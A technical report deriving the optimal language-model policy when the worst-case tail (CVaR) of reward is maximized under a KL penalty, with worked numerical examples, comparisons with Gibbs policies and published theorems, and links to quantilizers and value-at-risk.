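# Optimal policies when the worst-case tail of reward is maximized under a KL penalty

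## The objective and the quantities in it

Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over responses. Developers first train the model to imitate text and then fine-tune it, most often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons so that it can score any response, and an optimizer changes the language model so that its responses score higher. The optimizer usually maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this last step.

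A model that answers very well nineteen times out of twenty and dangerously once can have a higher mean reward than a model that answers decently every time. A developer who worries about the dangerous answer may prefer to maximize conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR is the mean reward of the worst share α of responses, for instance the worst 5 percent. The question is what the best model looks like when CVaR replaces mean reward in the objective and the KL penalty stays.

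### The usual problem and its solution

Fix one prompt. Write y for a response, r(y) for its reward and π(y) for the probability with which a model produces it. A model in this role is a policy, and the model before fine-tuning is the reference policy, π_ref. Responses have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference,

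KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π ever produces a response to which the reference gives probability zero, so only responses with π_ref(y) > 0 matter. The usual problem is to choose π to maximize

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the KL weight β > 0 is the price of one unit of divergence, in units of reward.

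The solution takes a few lines. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference,

π_G(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_G, with Z_G = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π_G(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z_G. Substitute this for r in the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z_G − β KL(π‖π_G).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π_G. So the Gibbs policy π_G is the unique optimum, and the maximum value is β log Z_G. By the same identity, a policy that falls short of the maximum by ε has a divergence of exactly ε/β from the Gibbs policy.

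Under the Gibbs policy, the density ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) grows exponentially with the reward. If one response scores β higher than another, its density ratio is e times as large, whether both rewards are high or both are low.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) made early use of this objective in *Sequence Tutor*, to tune recurrent networks that wrote melodies and molecular formulas. They derived the optimum token by token, with each token's probability proportional to the exponential of a value function. Multiplying those probabilities over a whole response gives the formula above. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, state the formula for whole responses and interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same policy with a Lagrange multiplier and shows that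 it is unique because the negative KL term is strictly concave.

Some authors replace the KL penalty with a constraint, maximizing expected reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δ. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the solution is again an exponential reweighting of the reference, with the exponent chosen so that KL(π‖π_ref) = Δ. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the same formulation. The penalty form is more convenient here.

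### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Once the policy is fixed, the reward of a sampled response is a random number. For a tail level α between 0 and 1, the value-at-risk (VaR) of the policy is the α-quantile of that number, the lowest reward level v such that at least a share α of responses score v or less:

VaR_α(π) = min{ v : P_π(r ≤ v) ≥ α }.

VaR marks where the bad tail begins but does not measure how bad the tail is. CVaR does, by averaging the outcomes in the tail. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gives an example from a portfolio of Japanese shares and options. One hedged version of the portfolio gains 205,927 or more with probability 0.95, but loses 1,183,040 on average in the remaining cases.

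If the reward has a continuous distribution, exactly a share α of responses lies at or below v = VaR_α(π), and CVaR is the conditional mean E_π[r | r ≤ v]. A discrete distribution needs more care, because a single reward level can straddle the boundary. Suppose that 10 percent of responses score below v, that another 30 percent score exactly v, and that α is 0.2. Then only a third of the responses at v belong to the worst fifth. CVaR counts just that part:

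CVaR_α(π) = (1/α) [ Σ_{r(y)<v} π(y) r(y) + (α − P_π(r < v)) · v ].

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) introduced this splitting of a probability atom in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* to extend their earlier work, which covered only continuous distributions. They work with losses and the upper tail, so their confidence level of 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here, and their minimum over thresholds becomes a maximum.

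A language model's rewards are always discrete in principle. The formula for continuous rewards is usually close enough when the reward model is fine-grained and there are very many possible responses, but it is badly wrong for a pass/fail grade. CVaR equals the ordinary mean at α = 1 and falls to the lowest reward the policy can produce as α approaches zero. For a fixed policy, CVaR changes continuously with α, whereas VaR can jump.

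### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition of CVaR refers to VaR, which itself depends on the policy, and this makes direct optimization awkward. Rockafellar and Uryasev removed the difficulty with a formula that needs no quantile. In terms of rewards, and with (x)₊ for x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, it reads

CVaR_α(π) = max over η of { η − E_π[(η − r)₊] / α }.

The maximizing threshold η is the VaR, as the slope of the expression in braces shows. Raising η slightly raises the first term by the same amount. It also increases the shortfall of every response that scores below η, and the formula subtracts 1/α times the average shortfall. The slope is therefore 1 − P_π(r ≤ η)/α, which is positive when less than a share α of responses score at or below η and negative when more than that share do. The expression is concave in η, so it peaks where the slope changes sign, which is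 at the α-quantile.

Setting η = v gives v − (1/α) Σ_{r(y)<v} π(y)(v − r(y)). Expanding the sum gives the discrete definition above, including the split atom.

A case with four responses makes this concrete. Let the reference policy produce A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, let their rewards be −4, 0, 1 and 3, and take α = 0.2. The mean reward is 0.6. The worst fifth of responses consists of all of A and a third of B, so the VaR is 0 and

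CVaR = (0.1 · (−4) + 0.1 · 0) / 0.2 = −2.

The formula should give the same number. The expression in braces is piecewise linear with kinks at the four rewards, so we only need to evaluate it at those points.

| η | E[(η − r)₊] | η − E[(η − r)₊]/0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 0 | 0.4 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −3 |
| 3 | 2.4 | −9 |

The maximum is −2, at η = 0. Conditioning on reward at or below the VaR would instead give −1, and conditioning on reward strictly below it would give −4.

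The maximizing η need not be unique. At α = 0.1, response A makes up the whole tail, so the slope between −4 and 0 is zero and every η in that interval gives the correct CVaR of −4. At α = 1, any η at or above the highest reward is a maximizer, and the formula returns the mean.

### The objective with CVaR

The objective studied from here on is, for each prompt separately, to choose π to maximize

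CVaR_α(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL term is outside the CVaR, so the tail average is taken over the raw rewards and the penalty is a single number for the whole policy. RLHF implementations often apply the penalty to each sample instead, subtracting β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from its reward. At α = 1 the two methods give the same objective, because the mean of a difference is the difference of the means. For smaller α, the tail average of penalized rewards is a different objective.

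The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns the problem into a joint maximization over π and η. For fixed η, this is an expected-reward problem with a transformed reward, so the Gibbs argument applies. In the financial setting, Rockafellar and Uryasev assume that the source of randomness, such as the market, is independent of the decision, and they call this essential for the main convexity results in their 2002 paper. That assumption fails here because the policy is itself the source of randomness. For each η the expression in braces is linear in π, so its maximum over η is convex in π, whereas a concave objective would be preferable for maximization.

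CVaR is convex in the policy, so a mixture of two policies can have a lower CVaR than the average of their separate CVaRs. For example, if one policy always earns 0 and the other always earns 1, an equal mixture has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5, while the average of the two separate CVaRs is 0.5. The KL penalty is also convex, so the full objective is one convex function minus another, and nothing so far rules out several separate peaks.

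The reward is random only because the policy samples its responses. The prompt and reward function are fixed, and the environment is deterministic because, as Jaques and colleagues point out, the text so far and the next token completely determine the next state. The fine-tuning literature uses similar names for two other kinds of risk.

One source of variation is uncertainty about the reward itself. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data and found that their scores for a single response typically had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. Another source is variation across prompts. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, take the worst share of episodes that start from many different prompts, so the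 tail can consist entirely of episodes from hard prompts.

### Why the penalty matters

When β is zero, the optimal policy is the same for every α. It always gives the response with the highest available reward, r_max, or any mixture of such responses if several tie. No policy can have a CVaR above r_max, and this one reaches it. Any policy that scores below r_max with positive probability has a lower CVaR, because the worst share α of its responses must include some of those lower scores. Korbak and colleagues make the same point for the ordinary mean, where they call the result distribution collapse. They also report that, in practice, tuning for reward alone has reduced models' fluency and diversity in tasks from translation to code generation.

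Without the KL penalty, a risk-averse developer and a risk-neutral one would train the same model, because a policy can stop being random. By contrast, an investor's attitude to risk always matters, because the market stays random whatever shares she buys.

The penalty prevents the collapse. Suppose a policy gave probability zero to some response that the reference can produce. Shifting a small probability ε onto that response would lower the CVaR by at most a constant times ε, because rewards are bounded. It would also reduce the penalty by an amount of order βε log(1/ε), which is larger once ε is small enough. An optimal policy therefore gives positive probability to every response that the reference can produce, at every α.

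This is not always welcome, since it includes the dangerous responses, but the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a reason to accept it. The penalty keeps the policy near the reward model's training data, and without the penalty the optimizer can settle on narrow responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

When the policy must stay random, α determines which changes to the reference make the best use of a given divergence. Using the same four responses with α = 0.2, we can compare two changes. The first doubles the probability of the best response, D, and shrinks the others in proportion. The second removes the worst response, A, and scales up the rest in proportion. Both changes produce almost exactly the same divergence.

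| Policy | A (−4) | B (0) | C (1) | D (3) | KL | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.60 | −2.0 |
| Double D | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.105 | 1.20 | −1.5 |
| Remove A | 0 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.105 | 1.11 | 0 |

With β = 1, doubling D scores 1.10 under the usual objective and removing A scores 1.01. Under the CVaR objective, doubling D scores −1.60 and removing A scores −0.11, so changing only α reverses the ranking. Neither policy is optimal for either objective, and removing A cannot be, because it gives A zero probability.

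The optimal policies for different α become more alike when β is very small or very large. Always answering D has a divergence of log 5, about 1.61, from the reference, so at any α the optimal policy has a CVaR of at least 3 − 1.61β. As β falls towards zero, every optimum therefore approaches the single best response, and as β grows, every optimum returns to the reference. Risk aversion affects the optimum mainly at intermediate values of β, where the penalty lets the policy move some of the probability but not all of it.

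## Deriving the optimal policy

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns the CVaR problem into a joint maximization over the policy and the threshold η. Solving for the policy at each η leaves a search over a single number, and the policy for the best η is optimal.

*Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, De Santi and colleagues, February 2026) gives the resulting policy in Theorem 4.2, for models that generate images and molecules. Theorem 1 of *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, October 2026) covers both this case and mixtures of CVaR and the mean. The argument does not depend on what kind of object a sample is, so it also applies to a language model's responses.

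### Swapping the two maximizations

With the formula for CVaR inserted, the problem is

max over π of max over η of { η − E_π[(η − r)₊]/α − β KL(π‖π_ref) }.

The KL term does not contain η, so we can move it inside the braces. The order of the two maximizations does not matter, because either order gives the largest value over all pairs (π, η). We can therefore maximize over the policy for each fixed η, then over η.

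For the lower tail, the optimizations over the policy and the threshold can be swapped even though CVaR is convex in the policy. Wang and colleagues also consider the upper tail, using the example of a chemist who wants the best tenth of generated molecules to be as good as possible and does not mind the rest. CVaR of the upper tail is a minimum over thresholds, and exchanging a maximum with a minimum is not always valid. They justify the exchange with Sion's minimax theorem, which applies because the expression is concave in the policy and convex in the threshold.

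The lower-tail formula also works in other problems where a decision affects the distribution of the reward. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), for example, uses it to choose when to stop a random process and collect a payoff.

### The policy at a fixed threshold

For fixed η, the first term in the braces is a constant. The other two form an ordinary expected-reward problem with the pseudo-reward −(η − r(y))₊/α. This is zero for every response that scores η or more, and it falls by 1/α for each unit by which a response falls short of η. Putting the pseudo-reward in place of r in the Gibbs formula gives

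π_η(y) = π_ref(y) exp(−(η − r(y))₊/(αβ)) / Z(η),

Z(η) = Σ π_ref(y) exp(−(η − r(y))₊/(αβ)).

The product αβ appears because the CVaR formula divides the shortfall by α and the Gibbs formula divides the reward by β. For each η, this policy is the only optimum because the strict concavity that *EXACT* uses for an ordinary reward holds for any fixed reward, including this one.

The Gibbs identity also gives the value of every other policy. For any π and any η,

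η − E_π[(η − r)₊]/α − β KL(π‖π_ref) = F(η) − β KL(π‖π_η), where F(η) = η + β log Z(η).

The right-hand side is largest at π = π_η, where it equals F(η). The maximum of the whole objective is therefore the maximum of F, and any η that maximizes F gives an optimal policy π_η.

There are no other optimal policies. To see this, take any π and set η equal to its VaR, which we can call v. The left-hand side is then the true objective value of π, so

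CVaR_α(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref) = F(v) − β KL(π‖π_v).

This equals the maximum of F only if v maximizes F and π = π_v. A policy can therefore fall short of the maximum because its VaR does not maximize F or because its probabilities differ from the best ones for that VaR.

The identity also shows that F(η) is a lower bound on the objective value of π_η, even when η is not optimal. The CVaR formula takes a maximum over thresholds, so its value at any one η is at most the CVaR of π_η. The bound is exact when η is the VaR of that policy.

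### The condition on the threshold

F is continuous. When η is below the lowest reward, no response falls short of η, so Z(η) = 1 and F(η) = η, which has slope 1. When η is above the highest reward, every response falls short of it, and F has slope 1 − 1/α, which is negative for α < 1. F therefore attains its maximum between the lowest and the highest reward.

Suppose for the moment that rewards are continuous, so that no single reward level has positive probability. Differentiating Z(η) brings down a factor −1/(αβ) for each response below η and nothing for the rest:

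Z′(η) = −Z(η) P_{π_η}(r < η) / (αβ).

The slope of F follows:

F′(η) = 1 + β Z′(η)/Z(η) = 1 − P_{π_η}(r < η)/α.

For a fixed policy, the expression in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula has the same slope, with that policy's probability in place of π_η's. At the maximum the slope is zero, so

P_{π_η}(r < η) = α.

The optimal threshold is thus the α-quantile of the policy that it defines, which is generally not the α-quantile of the reference policy. If a developer set the threshold at the top of the reference model's worst 5 percent of responses and trained against shortfalls from it, the threshold would usually be too low. Training removes many of the bad responses, so the new model's worst 5 percent includes responses that used to be average.

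### When several responses share a reward

A language model's rewards take finitely many values, so F has a kink at each reward level. As η passes a level, the responses at that level start to count as shortfalls. Just to the left of η the slope is 1 − P_{π_η}(r < η)/α, and just to the right it is 1 − P_{π_η}(r ≤ η)/α. At a maximum the left slope cannot be negative and the right slope cannot be positive, which gives

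P_{π_η}(r < η) ≤ α ≤ P_{π_η}(r ≤ η).

This is the general definition of an α-quantile. For some distributions, an interval of values satisfies it, and Rockafellar and Uryasev call the upper end of that interval VaR⁺. At an optimal policy with discrete rewards, however, only one value satisfies it, and both inequalities are strict.

When η lies between two neighbouring reward levels, the set of responses below η does not change, so Z(η) has the form a + b exp(−η/(αβ)) with a and b positive. The logarithm of such a sum is strictly convex, so F is strictly convex there and cannot have a peak. Every peak is therefore at a reward level. F reaches each peak with a positive slope, because a strictly convex piece that ended with slope zero would be higher just before its end. By the same reasoning, F leaves each peak with a negative slope. F can have several such peaks, and only the highest gives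 the optimum.

For language models, the optimal threshold is therefore always a reward that some response earns. The responses with that reward always have part of their probability inside the worst share α and part outside it. The splitting of a probability atom in the definition of CVaR thus occurs at every optimum with discrete rewards.

### The shape of the optimum

Dividing π_η by π_ref gives the density ratio, which has two parts:

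- for r(y) ≥ η, the density ratio is 1/Z(η);
- for r(y) < η, it is exp(−(η − r(y))/(αβ)) / Z(η).

The optimal policy keeps responses at or above the threshold η in the same proportions as the reference policy. If the reference produces one of these responses three times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, even if the rarer one scores much higher. Shifting probability between two such responses doesn't change the tail average, and for a given total probability at or above η, the KL penalty is smallest when the proportions match the reference.

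Below the threshold, the density ratio falls by a factor of e each time the reward drops by αβ. At β = 1 and α = 0.05, a reward 0.05 below the threshold reduces the ratio by a factor of e, and a reward 0.5 below the threshold reduces it by a factor of about 22,000.

This rate follows from a marginal argument. Moving a small probability ε from a response with reward r below η to a response above η raises CVaR by ε(η − r)/α, because the worst share α loses ε at reward r and gains ε at the threshold. The move also raises the KL penalty by βε times the difference between the two log density ratios. At the optimum the two increases are equal, so the log density ratios differ by (η − r)/(αβ).

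For continuous rewards, the quantile condition also fixes the height of the flat part. The optimal policy puts probability 1 − α at or above η, and it does so by multiplying every reference probability there by the same number. That number is therefore

1/Z(η) = (1 − α) / P_ref(r ≥ η).

Since Z(η) is an average of numbers no greater than 1, the ratio is at least 1. Therefore P_ref(r ≥ η) ≤ 1 − α, so the optimal threshold is never below the reference policy's own VaR. With discrete rewards, the density ratio on the flat part lies strictly between (1 − α)/P_ref(r ≥ η) and (1 − α)/P_ref(r > η), though the upper bound does not apply if η is the highest reward. The optimal threshold is still never below the reference VaR.

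Uniform rewards give a case that needs only a calculator. Let the reference's rewards be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, so that αβ = 0.1. The condition that a fifth of the probability lies below η becomes

1 − η = 0.4 (1 − exp(−10η)).

The left side falls with η and the right side rises, so there is one solution, η ≈ 0.601. The optimal policy roughly doubles the probability of every response with reward above 0.601, since 0.8/0.399 ≈ 2.0. This raises the CVaR from 0.10 under the reference to about 0.50. The reference's VaR is 0.2, far below the optimal threshold.

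### How the published theorems correspond

Both 2026 papers use α for the KL weight and β for the tail or confidence level, while this report uses β for the KL weight and α for the level. Liang and Yu minimize a cost, while Wang and colleagues maximize a reward.

| Quantity | Here | Wang and colleagues | Liang and Yu |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL weight | β | α | α |
| Share of worst samples | α | β | 1 − β |
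| Score of a sample | reward r | reward r | cost c = −r |
| Threshold | η | t | η, with opposite sign |
| One-variable function | F, maximized | F_L, maximized | G, minimized |

The swap is easy to miss in the formula of Wang and colleagues because the exponent contains the product αβ, which is the same in either notation. The factor in front of the logarithm differs, since they write t + α log(…), whereas F is η + β log(…). Their theorem assumes bounded rewards, and their paper assumes throughout that the reward has a continuous distribution under the reference. The form of the policy does not depend on continuity, but their proof that exactly the chosen share of probability lies below the threshold requires it. If the reward has ties, the two inequalities above replace that equality.

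Liang and Yu minimize (1 − λ) times the mean cost plus λ times the CVaR of the cost, plus the KL penalty. Setting λ = 1 leaves only the CVaR and the KL penalty. If we replace the cost c by −r, their threshold by −η and 1 − β by the tail share, their function G becomes −F, so minimizing G is the same as maximizing F.

For λ between 0 and 1, the pseudo-reward also contains (1 − λ)r. The log density ratio rises with reward at rate (1 − λ)/β above the threshold and at the steeper rate (1 − λ)/β + λ/(αβ) below it, so it is flat above the threshold only for pure CVaR. The condition on the threshold is the same for every positive λ, because Liang and Yu's expression for the slope of G is λ times a factor that is zero when the tail holds the chosen share of probability.

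Their theorem gives the optimum step by step, because a diffusion model produces an image through a series of denoising steps. A language model produces a response token by token, and the corresponding formula is short. Let s be a partial response and let W(s) be the average of exp(−(η − r)₊/(αβ)) over the completions that the reference policy would give it. The optimal probability of the next token t is

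π_η(t | s) = π_ref(t | s) W(st) / W(s),

where st is the partial response with t added. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole response cancels every W except the first and the last. The last is the exponential weight of the finished response and the first is Z(η), so the product is π_η(y). Jaques and colleagues' token-level solution for the mean has the same structure, with the ordinary reward in the exponent.

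### An example with five responses

In an example with α = 0.2 and β = 1, five responses have rewards −4, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.05, 0.25, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05. The reference's mean reward is 0.85. Its worst 20% consists of the 0.05 probability at reward −4 and 0.15 of the 0.25 probability at reward 0, so its CVaR is (0.05 × (−4) + 0.15 × 0)/0.2 = −1.

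Every peak of F lies on a reward level, so five evaluations settle the problem. At η = 2, for instance, the shortfalls are 6, 2 and 1 for the three lowest responses, and αβ = 0.2 turns them into exponents of −30, −10 and −5:

Z(2) = 0.05e⁻³⁰ + 0.25e⁻¹⁰ + 0.40e⁻⁵ + 0.25 + 0.05 ≈ 0.3027,

F(2) = 2 + log 0.3027 ≈ 0.805.

The table gives the same calculation at every level, with the two probabilities that the quantile condition compares with α = 0.2.

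| η | Z(η) | F(η) | P(r < η) under π_η | P(r ≤ η) under π_η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | −4 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 0.9500 | −0.051 | 0.000 | 0.263 |
| 1 | 0.7017 | 0.646 | 0.002 | 0.572 |
| 2 | 0.3027 | 0.805 | 0.009 | 0.835 |
| 3 | 0.0517 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 1 |

The highest value is at η = 2. The quantile condition also holds at 0, 1 and 3, so it does not identify the optimum on its own. The first row illustrates the lower bound. At η = −4, the policy π_η is the reference policy, whose objective value is −1, while F(−4) is −4.

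The optimal policy gives probability 0.25/0.3027 ≈ 0.826 to the response at 2 and 0.05/0.3027 ≈ 0.165 to the response at 3. Both are about 3.3 times as likely as under the reference, so their ratio stays five to one. The probability of the response at 1, which the reference produces most often, drops from 0.40 to about 0.009. The probability of the response at 0 drops to about 0.00004, and that of the response at −4 to about 10⁻¹⁴.

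About 0.009 of the probability lies below 2, so the worst fifth also includes 0.191 from the response at 2, which is 23 percent of that response's probability. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that CVaR is a weighted average of the VaR and the mean outcome strictly beyond it. Here the VaR of 2 has weight 0.955 and the mean of about 1.00 below it has weight 0.045, so CVaR ≈ 1.955. Subtracting the divergence from the reference, 1.150, gives F(2) = 0.805.

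### Comparison with a Gibbs policy at equal divergence

The natural comparison is the Gibbs policy, which maximizes mean reward under a KL penalty, but using β = 1 for both would be misleading. Below the threshold, the pseudo-reward falls five times as steeply as the raw reward, so at the same β the CVaR optimum moves much further from the reference here. Lowering the Gibbs policy's KL weight to about 0.542 gives it the same divergence as the CVaR optimum, 1.150.

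| Policy | −4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | KL | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.85 | −1.00 |
| CVaR optimum, β = 1 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.826 | 0.165 | 1.15 | 2.16 | 1.96 |
| Gibbs, β = 0.542 | <0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.393 | 0.497 | 1.15 | 2.38 | 1.40 |
| Gibbs, β = 1 | 0.0002 | 0.060 | 0.260 | 0.441 | 0.240 | 0.43 | 1.86 | 0.70 |

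At equal divergence, the CVaR optimum has a CVaR 0.55 higher than the Gibbs policy and a mean 0.22 lower. No policy with a divergence of 1.150 or less can have a CVaR above the optimum's 1.955, because its objective value would exceed the maximum of 0.805. By the same reasoning, no such policy can have a higher mean than the Gibbs policy.

The Gibbs policy produces the best response half the time, 9.9 times as often as the reference does. It still produces a response with reward below 2 about 11 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for the CVaR optimum. Both policies almost eliminate the disastrous response with reward −4, so most of the difference in CVaR comes from the mediocre response with reward 1. Maximizing CVaR at a level of 0.2 therefore suppresses mediocre responses as well as disasters, because mediocre responses make up most of the worst fifth when disasters are already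 rare.

In the last row of the table, where β = 1 for both policies, the CVaR optimum has a higher mean reward than the Gibbs policy (2.16 against 1.86), even though the Gibbs policy maximizes the mean minus the penalty. The CVaR optimum reaches the higher mean through a much larger divergence, which matters when interpreting experiments that use the same β for both.

Liang and Yu found a similar pattern. They steered a diffusion model on a synthetic two-dimensional distribution with heavy tails, once to lower the mean cost and once to lower the CVaR of the cost. The KL weight was 1 both times, and the tail share was 0.2. Compared with steering for the mean, steering for CVaR reduced the tail cost from 1.343 to 1.017 and the mean cost from 0.706 to 0.587. They attribute the lower mean cost to probability shifting away from high-cost regions and add that the objective does not guarantee it.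 A larger divergence at the same KL weight would also produce this result. If both samplers had been exact and had moved equally far from the reference, steering for CVaR could not have produced a lower mean cost than steering for the mean.

Wang and colleagues held computing time equal instead, at 82 GPU-hours per method. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 on ImageReward, a scoring model trained on human judgements of images. The original model had a mean reward of 0.271 and a CVaR of −1.147 at α = 0.2. Fine-tuning for the mean raised these to 0.852 and −0.370, and fine-tuning for CVaR raised them to 0.850 and −0.306. The extra gain in the tail is about twice the error margin they report for either CVaR figure, and it seems to come without noticeably lowering the mean. But equal computing time does not imply equal divergence. Their measure of image diversity fell from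 0.350 to 0.306 with the mean objective and to 0.289 with CVaR, so the model tuned for CVaR may have moved further from the original.

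## How the optimum differs from Gibbs policies and from other risk objectives

Any policy that gives positive probability to every response is a Gibbs policy for some reward, namely β times the log ratio of its density to the reference policy's. Calling the CVaR optimum "non-Gibbs" is therefore meaningful only once we specify which rewards are allowed.

### What "non-Gibbs" means

At a fixed threshold η, the optimum is the Gibbs policy for the pseudo-reward −(η − r)₊/α. But the best η depends on the reference policy. For given α and β, no single function g turns rewards into new rewards g(r) whose Gibbs policy is the CVaR optimum for every reference policy.

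The five-response example with α = 0.2 and β = 1 proves that no fixed function g of the reward makes the optimum a Gibbs policy for every reference. If such a g existed, the density ratio of the response at 3 would be exp((g(3) − g(2))/β) times that of the response at 2 for every reference. In the original example the threshold is 2 and the two density ratios are equal. If the two responses swap reference probabilities, the response at 3 has 0.25 and the response at 2 has 0.05. F(2) stays at 0.805, but F(3) rises from 0.038 to 1.615, so the optimal threshold becomes 3. The density ratio of the response at 3 is then e⁵ ≈ 148 times that of the response at 2, and no single g gives both this factor and the original factor of 1. The Gibbs policy for the raw reward gives a factor of e in both cases.

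After the swap, the threshold is the highest reward, so every other response falls below it and there is no flat stretch. The optimum is then exactly the Gibbs policy for the raw reward with KL weight αβ = 0.2. The same objective can produce an ordinary Gibbs policy from one reference and a quite different policy from another. Telling the two families apart takes at least three reward levels, because with a pass/fail reward the optimum is always either the reference itself or a Gibbs policy at some KL weight.

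### The limits in α

The optimum is the Gibbs policy at α = 1, and we can bound its divergence from that policy for smaller α. The mean reward is α times the CVaR plus 1 − α times the mean reward of the remaining responses, so it exceeds the CVaR by at most (1 − α)R, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. The CVaR optimum therefore falls short of the Gibbs policy by at most (1 − α)R on the ordinary objective, mean reward minus the KL penalty. By the Gibbs identity, its KL divergence from the Gibbs policy is at most (1 − α)R/β.

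If there are finitely many reward levels and α is close enough to 1, the optimal threshold is the highest reward, and the optimal policy is exactly the Gibbs policy with KL weight αβ. In the five-response example, this holds for every α above about 0.80.

As α approaches 0, the weight exp(−(η − r)/(αβ)) vanishes for every response below η and stays at 1 for the rest. Z(η) becomes P_ref(r ≥ η), and the threshold objective becomes

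F₀(η) = η + β log P_ref(r ≥ η).

The limiting policy is the reference conditioned on r ≥ η, with η chosen to maximize F₀. (If several thresholds tie, the limit needs more care.)

As α shrinks, CVaR tends to the lowest reward that the policy can produce. Among policies whose lowest reward is η, the one with the smallest divergence from the reference drops every response with reward below η and leaves the other proportions unchanged. Its divergence is −log P_ref(r ≥ η), and subtracting β times this from η gives F₀. In the five-response example, F₀ is 0.64 at η = 1, 0.80 at η = 2 and 0.004 at η = 3, so the limiting policy keeps only the two responses with reward of at least 2, which make up the top 30 percent of the reference. The optimum at α = 0.2 is already close to this limit, with 99.1 percent of its probability on those two responses.

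### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had earlier proposed sampling from the top share of a base distribution for a different purpose. In a paper for a 2016 workshop, she sought an agent that pursues a goal without taking it to extremes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her rule, the quantilizer, which ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q of some trusted distribution, such as the actions a human might take. If the trusted distribution is the reference policy and utility is reward, the α → 0 limit is a quantilizer with q = P_ref(r ≥ η).

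Taylor's argument for the rule is a bound on costs that nobody has managed to write into the utility function. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action it keeps by 1/q and gives the others zero. For any cost c(y) ≥ 0, known or unknown,

E_π[c] = Σ π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y)) · c(y) ≤ E_ref[c] / q.

An agent that samples from the top 10 percent therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that samples from the top 1 percent has at most a hundred times. The rule also maximizes expected utility under such a guarantee. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* restates this part of the proof: if no action may get more than t times its base probability, the best policy gives the top actions exactly that much and the rest nothing.

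Taylor fixes q in advance, so a developer knows the factor 1/q before seeing any rewards. In the CVaR limit, q results from maximizing F₀ and depends on β and the distribution of rewards. If rewards under the reference follow a standard normal distribution, the density at the optimal η divided by the probability of a reward above η equals 1/β. At β = 0.5, the policy keeps the top 6 percent of responses. At β = 0.2, it keeps fewer than one in a million, so the guarantee allows a cost more than a million times the reference's and is worth very little.

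For α above 0 the cutoff is gradual, but the same argument works. No density ratio exceeds 1/Z(η), so the expected harm is at most 1/Z(η) times the reference's, or 3.3 times in the five-response example at α = 0.2. This bound is for a single response. If a model gives ten independent responses and the harm depends on the combination, the bound rises to 3.3¹⁰, or roughly 150,000 times the reference's expected harm. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where quantilizers do badly, along with cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

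### VaR, entropic risk and the upper tail

Replacing CVaR with another risk measure in the same objective changes the optimal policy a good deal, so this shape depends on the choice of CVaR and not only on risk aversion in general.

**Value-at-risk.** Suppose a developer maximizes the α-quantile of reward minus the KL penalty. (The maximum is attained if we use VaR⁺.) To bring this quantile up to η, a policy must put no more than α of its probability below η. Write p = P_ref(r < η). If p ≤ α, the reference already qualifies and the cost is zero. Otherwise the cheapest policy puts exactly α below η and 1 − α at or above it, and keeps the reference's proportions inside each group, for the same reason that the CVaR optimum keeps them above its threshold. The density ratio takes two values, α/p below the threshold and (1 − α)/(1 − p) above it, and the divergence is

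α log(α/p) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

The last step is to choose the η that maximizes η minus β times the KL divergence it requires. In the five-response example the best η is again 2, but the disastrous response at −4 keeps 29 percent of its reference probability, the same fraction as the mediocre response at 1, because removing the worst responses first would not raise VaR.

Rostek's *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (2010) gives an axiomatic account of people who judge actions by a quantile of their outcomes. At the lowest quantile they maximize the worst outcome, and at the highest they maximize the best. Under a KL penalty, maximizing the lowest quantile gives the same quantilizer as CVaR, while maximizing the highest leaves the reference policy unchanged, because a reference that produces the best response with nonzero probability already has the highest possible top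 quantile.

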